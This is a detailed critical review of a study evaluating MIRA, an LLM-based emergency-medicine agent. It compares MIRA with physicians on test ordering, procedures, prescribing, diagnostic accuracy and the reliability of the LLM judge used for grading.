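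The sandbox probably caused some of the doctors' extra scans. If a doctor orders an ultrasound of the gallbladder but the Boston doctors had gone straight to a CT, the request fails and the doctor has to order the CT as well, which counts as one match and one extra. In a real hospital, the ultrasound might have answered the question without a CT. MIRA is less likely to have this problem because its planner has instructions to prefer the most accurate scan. If that leads it to choose CT for the abdomen, and the Boston hospital often did the same, MIRA would match the charts on the first attempt without having judged the patient's needs any better than the doctors did.

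The same preference for CT might explain MIRA's weakest result, which was in pancreatitis. The board-certified doctors missed fewer charted scans than MIRA in ten cases, and MIRA never did better than they did. Pancreatitis is the only diagnosis with a significant difference in imaging after correction. Gallstones are a common cause of pancreatitis, and doctors usually look for them with an ultrasound, which shows many stones that a CT misses. MIRA could leave out that ultrasound by going straight to CT.

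Across all 574 cases, MIRA never ordered two CTs of the same part of the body for one patient. This is reassuring because each CT adds to the patient's radiation dose.

### Cultures and other microbiology tests

Microbiology tests look for the organism behind an infection, for example by growing bacteria from blood or urine. The board-certified doctors missed fewer of the charted tests than MIRA in 47 cases, and MIRA missed fewer in 26. A simple count of these cases favours the doctors (p = 0.019), but the difference is not significant in a statistical test that also accounts for how many items each side missed (p = 0.138). Neither statistical test showed a significant difference between MIRA and the mixed-experience group.

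The team therefore told the referees that it had observed no differences in microbiology. That claim is a little too strong given the first result, but the evidence for a real advantage is weak.

The breakdown by diagnosis is more informative. In pneumonia and urinary tract infection, where a culture can show which antibiotic will work, MIRA did better in 20 cases and the board-certified doctors in 19. The doctors' whole advantage came from four other diagnoses:

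| Diagnosis | MIRA missed fewer | Board-certified doctor missed fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Diverticulitis | 2 | 11 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0 | 6 |
| Cholecystitis | 0 | 5 |
| Pancreatitis | 0 | 4 |

Cultures can be sensible in these patients too, for example when someone with diverticulitis has a high fever and bacteria may have entered the blood. But the board-certified doctors also ordered more microbiology tests that aren't in the charts than MIRA did in 48 cases, and fewer in 20. They seem to have been readier to order cultures in general, which would raise both the number of tests that match the charts and the number that don't.

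Neither side did well. The median share of missed tests was 100% for MIRA and for both groups of doctors.

### Operations and other procedures

A procedure request counted as a match if it named the recorded procedure or an equivalent one. An LLM judge decided which requests matched, and a board-certified surgeon agreed with every decision in a sample. The table shows how many of the charted procedures each side requested, along with its precision, which is the share of its requests that matched the chart.

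| Diagnosis | Procedures in chart | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed-experience group | Precision, MIRA | Precision, board-certified | Precision, mixed-experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 37 | 37 | 27 | 29 | 88% | 74% | 79% |
| Cholecystitis | 49 | 39 | 29 | 24 | 93% | 65% | 86% |
| Pancreatitis | 55 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 50% | 53% | 28% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 73 | 21 | 11 | 7 | 69% | 56% | 45% |
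| Urinary tract infection | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| Diverticulitis | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The charts contain one other procedure, for a patient with pulmonary embolism, which neither MIRA nor the doctors requested. Overall, MIRA requested 115 of the 224 charted procedures (51%), compared with 82 (37%) for the board-certified group and 72 (32%) for the mixed-experience group.

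MIRA did not achieve this by ordering nearly everything. Its precision was higher than that of either group of doctors in appendicitis, cholecystitis and pancreatic cancer, although the margins are uncertain. MIRA was also closer to the charts than both groups on the Tversky distance, which doubles the penalty for extra procedures. These figures address a criticism of the first manuscript, which reported only how many charted procedures each side found.

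MIRA's clearest lead is in appendicitis, where it requested 27 percentage points more of the charted procedures than the board-certified group (95% confidence interval 11 to 43). In cholecystitis, the lead was 20 points, with an interval from 0 to 39. In pancreatic cancer and pancreatitis, the intervals include values that favor the doctors. The intervals are safer to rely on than the corrected p-values in the supplementary tables, because some of those are smaller than the uncorrected ones, which a correction for multiple comparisons can't produce.

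Appendicitis is also the diagnosis where the choice of procedure is simplest, because the standard treatment is to remove the appendix. The board-certified doctors surely knew this, yet they did not request ten of the 37 operations. One referee suggested that a doctor who had missed something in the history might go wrong at every later step. This could explain some of the gap, because the team counted procedures in all cases, including those with a wrong diagnosis. But MIRA diagnosed only five more of the appendicitis cases correctly than these doctors did, so misdiagnosis probably accounts for no more than half of the missing operations.

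Ordinary practice may explain much of the rest. An emergency doctor who suspects appendicitis calls a surgeon, who examines the patient and decides whether to operate. The emergency doctor doesn't normally pick the operation from a catalogue. A doctor who followed this habit in the sandbox would admit the patient with the right diagnosis but get no credit for the operation. Other doctors may have searched for the operation and not found a suitable name.

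The numbers for pancreatic cancer and pancreatitis are low partly because of the coding, since one large operation can take up several entries in the chart. The chart can also include small interventions, such as the insertion of a midline (a long tube into a vein of the arm), which is an example in the LLM judge's instructions. MIRA may have chosen the right main treatment and still missed most of the codes, so its 21 of 73 in pancreatic cancer is a poor estimate of how often it would treat such a patient correctly. The same applies to the doctors' results.

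Diverticulitis shows the opposite problem. Most patients recover without an operation, and the charts of these 44 patients contain only three procedures. The board-certified group matched all three, but its precision of 10% implies that it made about 30 requests. MIRA matched none. Three procedures are too few to show who would choose better.

### The charge of over-ordering

One referee accepted the figures for blood tests but suggested, in the first round of review, that MIRA might simply have a lower threshold for testing. In the second round, the referee wrote that an agent that diagnoses better only by ordering more tests is "not necessarily intelligent — it is just expensive". The referee argued that in a real health system, such an agent would drive up costs and produce incidental findings, which are abnormalities that are unrelated to the patient's complaint but lead to more tests.

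The team had four replies:

- The sandbox counts single blood values, so the difference looks larger than it is. A median of seven more values is closer to a slightly broader routine panel than to an expensive work-up.
- MIRA requested only about half of the values that the Boston hospital had measured, so it tested less than real doctors had.
- The difference was limited to cheap blood values. MIRA did not order more scans, which cost far more and can do harm through radiation, contrast dye and incidental findings.
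- Some of the additional values make treatment safer, such as those that show how well the kidneys work.

The team's reply about scans is its most convincing. MIRA ordered fewer extra scans than either group of doctors, and even if the sandbox exaggerates the doctors' extras, there is no sign that MIRA orders scans too readily. But the team goes too far when it also argues that doctors request more imaging because they missed fewer of the charted scans in 46 cases, while MIRA missed fewer in 22. Those figures show that MIRA left out scans the Boston doctors had considered worthwhile, which may have avoided unnecessary imaging or been a mistake.

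The comparison with the Boston hospital is weaker. The team says some of the charted values come from routine panels, so the Boston figure may already include a lot of unnecessary testing. The number of values is also a poor measure of cost. A laboratory runs a complete blood count on one sample in one machine, whether the doctor wants two of the values or all twelve. If MIRA's 18 or so matching values came from the same panels as the 36 in the chart, the hospital would save almost nothing. Likewise, MIRA's longer lists would cost little more than the doctors' lists if the extra values came from the same panels.

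Cheap tests can lead to expensive follow-up. Laboratories usually set the normal range so that about 95% of healthy people fall within it. If the values were independent, measuring seven more would give a healthy person a 30% chance of at least one abnormal result among them (1 − 0.95^7). The real figure is somewhat lower because many blood values rise and fall together. Most such results need only a second look, but some lead to further tests. For example, a D-dimer test costs little, but a raised value often leads to a CT of the lung arteries. The sandbox can show only part of this effect because any test that the Boston doctors didn't run comes back as "N/A", so MIRA's extra tests can never cause a false alarm.

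The safety argument about kidney function is a good reason to measure creatinine and potassium, but it doesn't justify every additional value on a list that includes the proportions of five types of white blood cell.

The replies don't settle whether the additional blood tests made MIRA's diagnoses more accurate. One reason to doubt it is that the board-certified doctors requested the fewest blood values and still diagnosed better than the mixed-experience group. Another is that, for most of the eight conditions, a scan is more decisive than a long list of blood values, and MIRA had no advantage in finding the charted scans. The team could have tested this directly by rerunning the cases without the instruction to request a comprehensive list, or with a limit on the number of values. The referee had asked for experiments of this kind, but the team answered with the arguments above and a longer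 discussion of costs. In the next round, the referee accepted that the over-ordering was limited to blood tests that do little harm.

### An agent that watches the costs

As a remedy, the team proposes a second agent, called an "economic steward". It would track what MIRA had already spent on a patient's tests, scans and procedures, and check each new request against guidelines, the hospital's own rules and, where relevant, price lists. It could then veto a low-value test or suggest a cheaper one that the guidelines also accept. At the referee's request, the team added that the steward should be much stricter about another CT than about another blood value.

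The idea of a steward comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which has a component in this role. According to the MIRA team, MAI-DxO diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians and at about 20% lower cost. The team has not built a steward for MIRA, and judging by its own figures, one would probably have found little to cut in these 311 cases. MIRA ordered few extra scans, and removing individual blood values would save very little money. A steward could be more useful for patients with vague complaints, when a doctor may order a scan just to be safe. But these cases probably include few such patients, because the emergency doctors' diagnosis matched the discharge diagnosis in every case.

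## How MIRA prescribes medication

MIRA uses its Medication tool to record the drugs a patient already takes at home and to start new treatment. The team scored the home medication entries against the Boston charts and the new treatment against medical guidelines. MIRA did much better than the doctors at both, but most of its lead comes from entries that emergency doctors often leave to colleagues or had little reason to make for a simulated patient.

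### A prescription, field by field

Each drug order has eight fields. The supplementary information to *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* shows them filled in for ceftriaxone, the antibiotic from earlier examples. This sample order comes from the planner's instructions and is not one that MIRA placed for a patient.

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Drug name | Ceftriaxone | The drug |
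| Dosage text | 1 g IV every 24 hours | The whole instruction in words |
| Dosage value | 1 | The amount in one dose |
| Dosage unit | g | Grams |
| Period | 24 | The length of the interval |
| Period unit | h | Hours |
| Frequency | 1 | The number of doses in each interval |
| Route | Intravenous | Into a vein |

Each order gives the dosing instruction twice, as text for people and as separate values for software, and the two versions can conflict. The team published one of MIRA's real medication lists, with 31 entries and the drug names removed. The text of one entry is "6 mg daily, 4 mg in the evening, and 4 mg at bedtime", or 14 mg a day. The separate values in an order have room for only one dose, and MIRA entered 6 mg once a day instead of splitting the drug into three orders. A pharmacy program that read only those values would supply less than half the intended amount.

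MIRA has to put some common instructions into the text because the tool has no field for them. The tool can't mark a drug as "as needed", so a laxative that the patient should take only for constipation appears in the values as a regular daily dose. It also has no field for a stop date, a one-time dose, or pausing a home medicine.

### Recording the drugs taken at home

In hospitals, medication reconciliation means finding out what a patient takes, entering it in the record and deciding what to continue, change or pause. MIRA gets the list of drugs from the patient agent. Of the 574 patients, 156 took no drugs and one took 34. MIRA recorded all 26 drugs that another patient took.

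To score the entries, the team had a language model convert each chart's free-text list into the same fields as MIRA's orders. The model also matched brand names to generic names, so Lipitor and atorvastatin counted as one drug. A physician checked 466 converted entries and agreed with every detail in 97.4% of them. Ordinary software then compared the lists for the 311 cases the doctors had also worked through.

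| | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed-experience group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed drugs recorded by name | 95.2% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| The same, with credit for "continue home medications" | | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| Average per patient, with that credit for the doctors | 72.8% | 9.0% | 15.3% |

The board-certified doctors typed out 13 of the 1,376 drugs that patients were already taking at home. That figure is too low to measure the skill of experienced specialists, and it supports the first referee's objection that the gap between MIRA and the doctors measured compliance with a prompt. In the peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the team replied that it had asked the doctors to prescribe the relevant drugs and not to defer the task. But it accepted that emergency doctors often leave the full list to the doctor who admits the patient. The team gave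 credit for "continue home medications", moved the results out of the main paper, and now describes them as a measure of complete documentation, not clinical superiority.

The credit helps only doctors who wrote the phrase or something like it. Most evidently wrote nothing about home medicines for most of their patients. The team attributes this to the priorities of a busy department. It cites one study in which assembling the best possible medication history took a median of 24 minutes, and another in which emergency doctors spent only about two minutes of each hour on such tasks. This explanation fits real hospitals better than the sandbox, where no other patients were waiting. Habit and tedium are more likely causes. A complete list for the simulated patient with 26 drugs meant filling in up to 208 fields.

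The first referee also wondered whether the simulation had given the doctors too little information. That is unlikely, because MIRA got nearly the whole list from the same patient agent.

Another referee called the task information extraction, a much easier job than choosing treatment. The team answered that MIRA also has to decide which home drugs to continue and which to pause. It does, but the score covers only each drug's name, dose, schedule and route. If a patient who takes a blood thinner needs an operation, MIRA gets full credit for recording the drug whether or not it pauses the treatment.

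MIRA's details were also mostly right. Its doses matched the chart in 95.6% of comparisons and its routes in 96.4%. All the required details matched for 88.0% of the drugs. The team points out that the other 12% aren't necessarily mistakes, because many charts give no dose or frequency and MIRA had to propose one. But a dose that MIRA has guessed looks the same as one that the patient has confirmed, and a doctor who trusts the list may continue it. In the published list, MIRA handled one missing frequency better by writing "frequency to be confirmed".

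MIRA rarely recorded a home drug that the patient didn't take. By the team's count, 99.6% of its entries were on the chart's list, compared with 98.9% for the board-certified group and 99.2% for the mixed-experience group when both groups received credit for the shorthand. A physician removed appropriate new treatments before the team calculated these percentages, so the figures can't show whether anyone prescribed too much.

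The 95.2% is convincing as a measure of how well MIRA does clerical work. One referee, a surgeon, called medication reconciliation a tedious task at which AI can excel, and a nearly complete draft would save the admitting doctor a lot of typing.

### Why the average per patient is lower

The 95.2% figure pools all the drugs, so a patient with 26 drugs counts 26 times as much as a patient with one. When the team averaged each patient's share instead, MIRA reached only 72.8%. A gap like this would normally mean MIRA did badly with patients who take few drugs.

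The other numbers make that very unlikely. MIRA missed about 63 of 1,319 drugs. Even if each had been a patient's only drug, they would barely lower the average that far. According to the table's caption, the average covers only patients with at least one listed drug, but the calculation probably included patients without any and scored them zero. Those patients make up 27% of the 574 cases, so even a perfect agent would average only about 73%.

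Precision shows the same gap. Only 5 of MIRA's 1,261 entries counted as wrong, yet its average precision per patient was 74.0%. Five wrong entries are too few to lower the average that much, but it would fall about that far if a quarter of patients automatically scored zero. If this explanation is right, MIRA recorded more than 95% of the drugs for the average patient who took any, and the doctors' averages are too low for the same reason.

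### How the team scored new treatment

The team scored new treatment against guidelines, most of them published in 2019 or 2020, because the Boston charts are a poor standard for new prescriptions. Some charts date from 2008, and guidelines have changed since. Hospitals also stock different drugs, and emergency staff don't always record what they give in a hurry.

For seven of the eight diagnoses (all except pancreatic cancer), the team extracted the treatment recommendations by hand and chose which types of treatment to check. An LLM judge received the recommendations, the diagnosis and the full list of prescribed drugs, then marked each type of treatment as correct or not. In the team's example, a patient with cholecystitis gets a suitable antibiotic and a painkiller but no intravenous fluids, which counts as two correct decisions out of three.

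A physician repeated 256 of these judgments and agreed with 242. The judge made no more mistakes on MIRA's prescriptions than on the doctors', so its errors can't explain a large difference between them. The judge's instructions cover whether a drug is a recommended option but don't mention the dose, so the score mainly reflects the choice of drug.

The comparison with the board-certified group covers 210 patients. Judging by the patient counts, the team seems to have included only those whom both MIRA and the doctor diagnosed correctly. In appendicitis, for example, the doctors missed 5 of the 43 diagnoses, MIRA missed none, and the comparison covers 38 patients. Excluding misdiagnosed patients keeps a wrong diagnosis from counting twice, but it leaves out the patients most likely to get the wrong drug.

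### Where MIRA's lead comes from

MIRA followed the guidelines in 81% of decisions, compared with 50% for the board-certified group. On a slightly different set of patients, MIRA also followed them in 81% of decisions, compared with 45% for the mixed-experience group. The table totals the published counts by treatment type for the comparison with the board-certified group.

| Type of treatment | Decisions | MIRA correct | Board-certified group correct |
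|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | 187 | 161 (86%) | 62 (33%) |
| Antibiotics | 172 | 136 (79%) | 106 (62%) |
| Intravenous fluids | 66 | 49 (74%) | 31 (47%) |
| Blood thinners | 38 | 37 (97%) | 33 (87%) |
| Nutrition | 32 | 20 (63%) | 14 (44%) |
| All | 495 | 403 (81%) | 246 (50%) |

MIRA made 157 more correct decisions than the doctors, and 99 of them were about painkillers. The doctors ordered a suitable painkiller for 17 of 32 patients with pancreatitis, which is very painful. On a real ward, they would be unlikely to leave the other 15 without one. When the team scored the Boston charts in the same way, adherence was generally high for painkillers and fluids, so doctors do order them for real patients. In the sandbox, forgetting them had no consequences, and MIRA's planner had explicit instructions to consider painkillers and supportive care.

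The standard for painkillers also gives little detail. For appendicitis and pneumonia, the team's summary only adds the word "Analgetics" to the guideline. For pulmonary embolism, it recommends morphine or diazepam "if necessary", yet the judge apparently marked a missing painkiller as a failure, so a doctor could lose the point for sensibly not prescribing one to a patient without pain.

Blood thinners are the essential treatment for pulmonary embolism. MIRA chose correctly for 37 of 38 patients and the doctors for 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

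### Antibiotics

Choosing an antibiotic takes more judgment than adding a painkiller, and MIRA's results were uneven.

| Diagnosis | Patients | MIRA | Board-certified group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 38 | 55% | 13% |
| Cholecystitis | 34 | 71% | 82% |
| Urinary tract infection | 23 | 78% | 22% |
| Diverticulitis | 33 | 91% | 85% |
| Pancreatitis | 32 | 97% | 100% |
| Pneumonia | 12 | 100% | 67% |

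MIRA's weakest result was in appendicitis. The guideline recommends a single dose of a broad-spectrum antibiotic in the hour before the first incision. In many hospitals, the operating team gives that dose, which may explain why the emergency doctors so rarely ordered it. This doesn't excuse MIRA's result, because MIRA is instructed to complete the treatment. The planner's example of a good order, ceftriaxone with metronidazole, would have been suitable. The paper doesn't report whether MIRA failed to order antibiotics or ordered unsuitable ones.

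In cholecystitis, the doctors did better than MIRA. They were right where MIRA was wrong for seven patients, and the reverse was true for three. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time, so it doesn't establish that the doctors choose better, and it doesn't support the idea that MIRA does. The mixed-experience group scored only 21% in cholecystitis, on a slightly different set of patients. A few doctors' habits probably explain such a large difference between the two groups, given how many cases each doctor handled.

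The doctors' low score of 22% in urinary tract infection may partly reflect the standard used, which was an American teaching article. The doctors probably trained in Germany, where the preferred drugs differ. Some may also have waited for the urine culture or left the choice of drug to the ward team.

Pancreatitis is the only diagnosis where the judge could give credit for leaving a drug out. Antibiotics don't help most of these patients, and the guideline recommends them only for an infected pancreas. The doctors got all 32 decisions right and MIRA got 31 right. For the other diagnoses, ordering nothing loses the point, but ordering an extra drug seldom does. The overall score therefore favours an agent that orders a lot, and MIRA has instructions to do so.

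### The safety review

The first manuscript contained no check for dangerous prescriptions. After the first referee objected, a board-certified physician reviewed 468 of MIRA's orders in 56 cases, covering both home medicines and new drugs. The physician had the full patient data and looked for:

- serious interactions between drugs
- doses that don't fit the patient's kidney function
- drugs to which the patient is allergic
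- drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, ordered without a documented reason
- unsafe opioid prescriptions, such as a high daily dose or a combination with a sedative like diazepam
- duplicate treatment

The physician found none of these problems except duplicates and unclear instructions. That is reassuring, but 56 patients are too few to rule out rare dangers. With no cases in 56, the true rate of serious interactions could still be as high as about 6%. The evidence on allergies and kidney-related dosing is weaker still, because only some of the 56 patients will have had an allergy or poor kidney function. The physician didn't review the doctors' prescriptions in this way, so nobody knows whether MIRA prescribed more safely than they did.

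The same physician judged every field of each order except the drug name:

| Field | Incorrect, out of 468 |
|---|---|
| Route | 15 |
| Dosage value | 11 |
| Dosage unit | 8 |
| Frequency | 4 |
| Period | 2 |
| Dosage text | 1 |
| Period unit | 1 |

The written instruction was wrong in only one order, but the numeric dosage value was wrong in 11. So at least ten orders had a correct written instruction next to an incorrect number. A nurse who read the instruction would have given the right dose, but a pump or pharmacy program might have used the number. Automatically comparing the two could catch many of these errors. The team doesn't report how far off the numbers were.

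### What the team extended to more cases

In the second round, another referee called 56 cases too few for an autonomous agent. The team responded with three analyses of the 311 cases shared with the doctors. It calculated the precision of the home medication lists, counted duplicates and examined the new drugs for acute problems other than the main illness. The checks for interactions, kidney doses, allergies, heart rhythm and opioids still covered 56 cases.

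The added safety analyses cover only the shared cases, just over half of the 574, so the referee was too generous in crediting the team with expanding the evaluation "to the full cohort". The checks most likely to reveal a dangerous prescription still covered only the small sample.

For acute problems, MIRA corrected abnormal potassium levels and treated symptoms such as swelling and constipation more consistently than either group of doctors. As with painkillers, the doctors may have expected the ward to handle what they didn't order. The team found no clear errors in any group, though it judged a few orders unnecessary. Most of these were antibiotics for patients with pulmonary embolism, four ordered by MIRA and two by the mixed-experience group. The orders were cautious, since these patients had signs that could also mean an infection, such as a cough or fever.

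### Duplicate orders

Duplicates made up 4.62% of MIRA's medication entries, compared with 6.81% for the board-certified group and 0.72% for the mixed-experience group. MIRA entered many more drugs than the doctors did, so it probably produced more duplicates in total than either group. The team notes that MIRA's rate is about half the 9% that a study found on printed pharmacy lists in Sweden. That is a modest standard for software, which can check for duplicates automatically.

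At a rate of 4.62%, the 468 orders in the safety review would contain about 22 duplicates, but the team describes only three cases from that review. The larger count may include harmless overlaps that the reviewer didn't think were worth flagging.

The first case is the double order of ondansetron, a plain duplicate.

The second patient had a pulmonary embolism and received two blood thinners, warfarin and enoxaparin. Starting them together is standard because warfarin tablets take several days to work, and enoxaparin injections protect the patient until then. But MIRA didn't specify that the injections should stop after five to seven days. If staff continued both, the patient could bleed dangerously. The team argues that doctors would normally correct this on the ward, which is probably true, but the order shouldn't rely on them noticing that the stop date is missing.

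The third case is the patient with diabetes and the very high potassium level. MIRA correctly recorded the two insulins the patient takes regularly and added the emergency insulin as a single intravenous dose of 10 units. The reviewer found the treatment reasonable but wanted clearer instructions. A nurse who mistook the single dose for a recurring one could give it again and cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar.

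In the second and third cases, MIRA chose the right drugs but left out, or gave only vaguely, an instruction that the tool has no field for. Adding a stop date field and a "give once" option would probably do more to prevent these problems than a better language model would.

### Drugs without effects

The drugs MIRA orders have no effect on the simulated patient, so the scores cover only the orders themselves. MIRA never had to monitor a patient's response to a drug or adjust the treatment, which is much of the work on a ward. Doctors find the right dose of warfarin by repeating a blood test over several days, and they change an antibiotic if the fever persists. After giving an opioid, they check that the pain has eased and that the patient is still breathing normally.

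Allergies are only partly testable, because the patient agent denies any that the history doesn't mention.

Nobody had to carry out the orders in the sandbox, so an entry with 14 mg in the text and 6 mg in the dosage value stayed on the list. A pharmacist would probably have called about the mismatch.

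## Diagnosis and the decision to admit

MIRA ends every case by naming a diagnosis. It named the right disease in 510 of the 574 cases, or 88.9%. In the 311 cases that doctors also worked through, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for the six physicians in the mixed-experience group. Some press texts wrongly attribute the 78.1% to six physicians.

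Neither MIRA nor the doctors had a list of possible answers to choose from. The doctors may have had a small advantage, because someone who works through 78 cases can notice that the same few diseases keep coming up, while MIRA started each case with no memory of the others.

### What the paired counts show

MIRA and the doctors saw the same patients, so the team could compare them case by case. MIRA and the board-certified doctor were both right in 225 cases and both wrong in 20. In the other 66, MIRA alone was right in 48 and the doctor alone in 18.

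The team used McNemar's test, which looks only at these 66 disagreements. If MIRA and the doctors were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and about 33 would go each way. A split at least as uneven as 48 to 18 would happen by chance about 3 times in 10,000. Luck in which patients were included is therefore a very poor explanation for MIRA's lead, though four doctors are still a small sample. MIRA got 30 more cases right, a lead of 9.6 percentage points, but the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 15 points.

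Against the mixed-experience group, the split was 64 to 14. Those counts give the group an accuracy of 71.7%. The published figure is 71.1%, a difference of two cases that does not change the overall result.

The supplementary information to *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* gives the number of cases for each disease that only MIRA or only the doctor diagnosed correctly, but not the total that each got right. The treatment scores seem to cover exactly the patients whom both diagnosed correctly, so adding that number to the cases only one side got right gives that side's total. The tables for the two groups of doctors give the same totals for MIRA. Pancreatic cancer had no treatment score, so its figures come from subtracting the other diseases from the overall result.

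| Diagnosis | Cases | MIRA correct | Board-certified correct | Mixed-experience correct | Only MIRA right | Only board-certified right | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 43 | 43 | 38 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 40 | 33 | 26 | 8 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 41 | 40 | 39 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 39 | 36 | 34 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 |
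| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 38 | 36 | 31 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 34 | 27 | 27 | 11 | 4 | 0.71 |
| All | 311 | 273 | 243 | 223 | 48 | 18 | |

The p-values compare MIRA with the board-certified group. None is below 0.05, so the study doesn't show that MIRA beats these doctors at any particular disease. It doesn't show that they are equal either, because there were too few disagreements to tell. In appendicitis, all five disagreements favored MIRA, but five coin tosses all land on the same side one time in sixteen. After correcting for testing eight diseases, a disease needed at least nine disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance. Pancreatitis had nine, but one favored the doctor.

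The results give little support to The Decoder's report that MIRA outperformed doctors in diagnosing conditions like pancreatic cancer and pneumonia. MIRA and the board-certified group each diagnosed 18 of 21 pancreatic cancer cases correctly. For pneumonia, MIRA was right and the doctors wrong in 8 cases, and the reverse was true in 3, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than one time in five. Against the mixed-experience group, only the difference in pancreatitis was significant after correction, with a split of 15 to 1 in MIRA's favor.

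The table also shows that MIRA was weakest on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, missing about a quarter of them, while it missed none of the appendicitis cases. Its overall score therefore depends on the mix of patients. Appendicitis makes up 26% of the full set of 574 but only 14% of the shared cases, which helps explain why MIRA's accuracy is slightly higher on the full set. A department that sees many elderly patients with infections should expect accuracy below 88.9%.

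### Where the lead may come from

Pancreatitis and urinary tract infection account for 14 of the 30 cases in MIRA's net lead over the board-certified group. Each diagnosis often depends on a single laboratory test, lipase for pancreatitis and urinalysis for urinary tract infection. A doctor who forgot to tick lipase in the sandbox's long list of blood values could easily miss pancreatitis, while MIRA had instructions to test comprehensively. The doctors also skipped the physical examination more often than MIRA did.

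If that is the explanation, the lead reflects thoroughness in a tedious interface more than medical reasoning. The team could check by counting how many of the 48 patients had a decisive test result in the record that the doctor never requested, a count it hasn't published. Thoroughness is still useful in a real department, where tired doctors also forget tests. But a hospital could get much of the same benefit from a standard panel that includes lipase for everyone with upper abdominal pain.

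Pulmonary embolism fits this explanation. A CT report usually shows whether a patient has one, MIRA and the doctors had access to the same reports, and MIRA got only one more case right. Appendicitis fits less well, because a scan is often enough to diagnose it too, yet the doctors missed five cases.

### How an answer was marked

MIRA and the doctors typed their diagnoses as free text, so the team used an LLM judge based on GPT-4o to decide which answers were right. For each case, the judge received the recorded diagnosis, the answer and a matching criterion, usually just the name of the disease. It had to explain its decision before marking the answer as true or false.

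The judge's instructions tell it to consider mostly the criterion and not specific details. They include these examples:

| Recorded diagnosis | Answer | Criterion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | Complicated appendicitis with local peritonitis and perforation | Appendicitis | True |
| Acute appendicitis with appendicolith | Appendicitis without local peritonitis | Appendicitis | True |
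| Acute cholecystitis | Choledocholithiasis with possible cholecystitis | Cholecystitis | True |
| Acute cholecystitis | Appendicitis with local peritonitis | Cholecystitis | False |

A broad rule is sensible because two doctors rarely write a diagnosis in the same words, and the recorded diagnoses are often vague billing terms. Under this rule, 88.9% is the share of patients for whom MIRA named the right disease, whether or not it got the severity right. For example, the judge would accept "inflamed appendix" for a patient with a perforated (burst) one, or the reverse, even though a perforated appendix can spread infection through the abdomen and needs more urgent and longer treatment.

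The answer in the third example also gets credit for a hedge. It diagnoses choledocholithiasis (gallstones in the bile duct) and only adds that cholecystitis is possible. An agent that habitually lists a second or third possibility could gain points this way. MIRA had limited room to do so because the Admission tool asks for the diagnosis "in short form". The team doesn't report how often either side named more than one disease.

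### Whether the judge can be trusted

Because the judge runs on the same model as MIRA, it might give higher scores to answers in MIRA's style. In the peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the first referee suggested either having clinicians re-score 10 to 20% of the cases for the tasks that no human had yet checked or using a judge from another company, such as Anthropic's Claude, and the team chose clinicians.

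A board-certified physician independently marked a sample of the diagnoses and agreed with the judge on 96.5% of them. The team doesn't give the sample size, but the published rates fit about 200 answers with seven disagreements. Five of these were about MIRA's answers: the judge rejected three diagnoses that the physician accepted, and accepted two that the physician rejected. The other two were about the doctors' answers, one in each direction. The judge was slightly stricter with MIRA, if there was any difference.

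The team also looked at 37 patients for whom the physician had marked both MIRA's diagnosis and a doctor's. The judge agreed with the physician on both answers for 34 patients, and differed on MIRA's answer for two and on the doctor's for one. A sample of 37 could easily miss a small bias. But to produce MIRA's 30-case lead, the judge would have had to wrongly favour MIRA in nearly one case in ten, and a bias that large would have shown up in the larger sample.

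Writing style also had little opportunity to affect the grading, because the judge compared a short phrase with a known answer. That is much easier than deciding which of two long explanations is better. The judge's instructions also called every answer the "assistant's diagnosis", so they did not reveal whether a doctor or MIRA wrote it.

The large checks on guideline judgments and home medicines had similar results. The check on procedures is much weaker evidence than its perfect score suggests. It drew on 112 patients but covered only 17 matched procedures. The judge and the surgeon agreed on all 17, but the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 80%. The published counts also cover only whether they called a match exact or similar, so they don't include correct procedures that the judge failed to match.

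For diagnosis, there is strong evidence against this objection, though it was worth raising. A second judge from another company would have been cheap to add and could have marked every answer instead of a sample.

### Whether the recorded diagnosis was right

A good judge is of little use if the recorded diagnosis is wrong. The first referee asked for a panel of emergency physicians to reach their own consensus from the information available on arrival. The team instead relied on the single physician who reviewed 90 cases and agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time.

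Even a perfect result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 4%. The check was also easier to pass than the one the referee had proposed. The physician apparently assessed an existing diagnosis, and agreeing with a reasonable answer is easier than reaching it independently.

Wrong records lower the scores of both MIRA and the doctors. They could favour MIRA only if it tended to make the same mistakes as the Boston hospital, which would be surprising unless it had learned from that hospital's records.

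### Whether GPT-4o had seen the cases before

Training contamination means a model has already seen the test material during training, so it may remember answers instead of working them out. The first referee raised this concern about MIMIC-IV in the third round of review, having earlier suggested running MIRA on several thousand more cases, especially from outside MIMIC-IV. The team declined, noting that its 574 cases already exceeded the numbers in related work. That fairly answers a complaint about sample size, but having more cases from the same database does not rule out contamination.

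The team argues against contamination mainly on the grounds that access to MIMIC-IV is restricted. The restrictions make it unlikely that a web crawler would find the whole database. They are less effective against fragments, because a registered user can still paste a record into a chatbot or publish an excerpt. Contamination is also a concern for o1-preview, which writes MIRA's plans, because OpenAI doesn't disclose that model's training data either.

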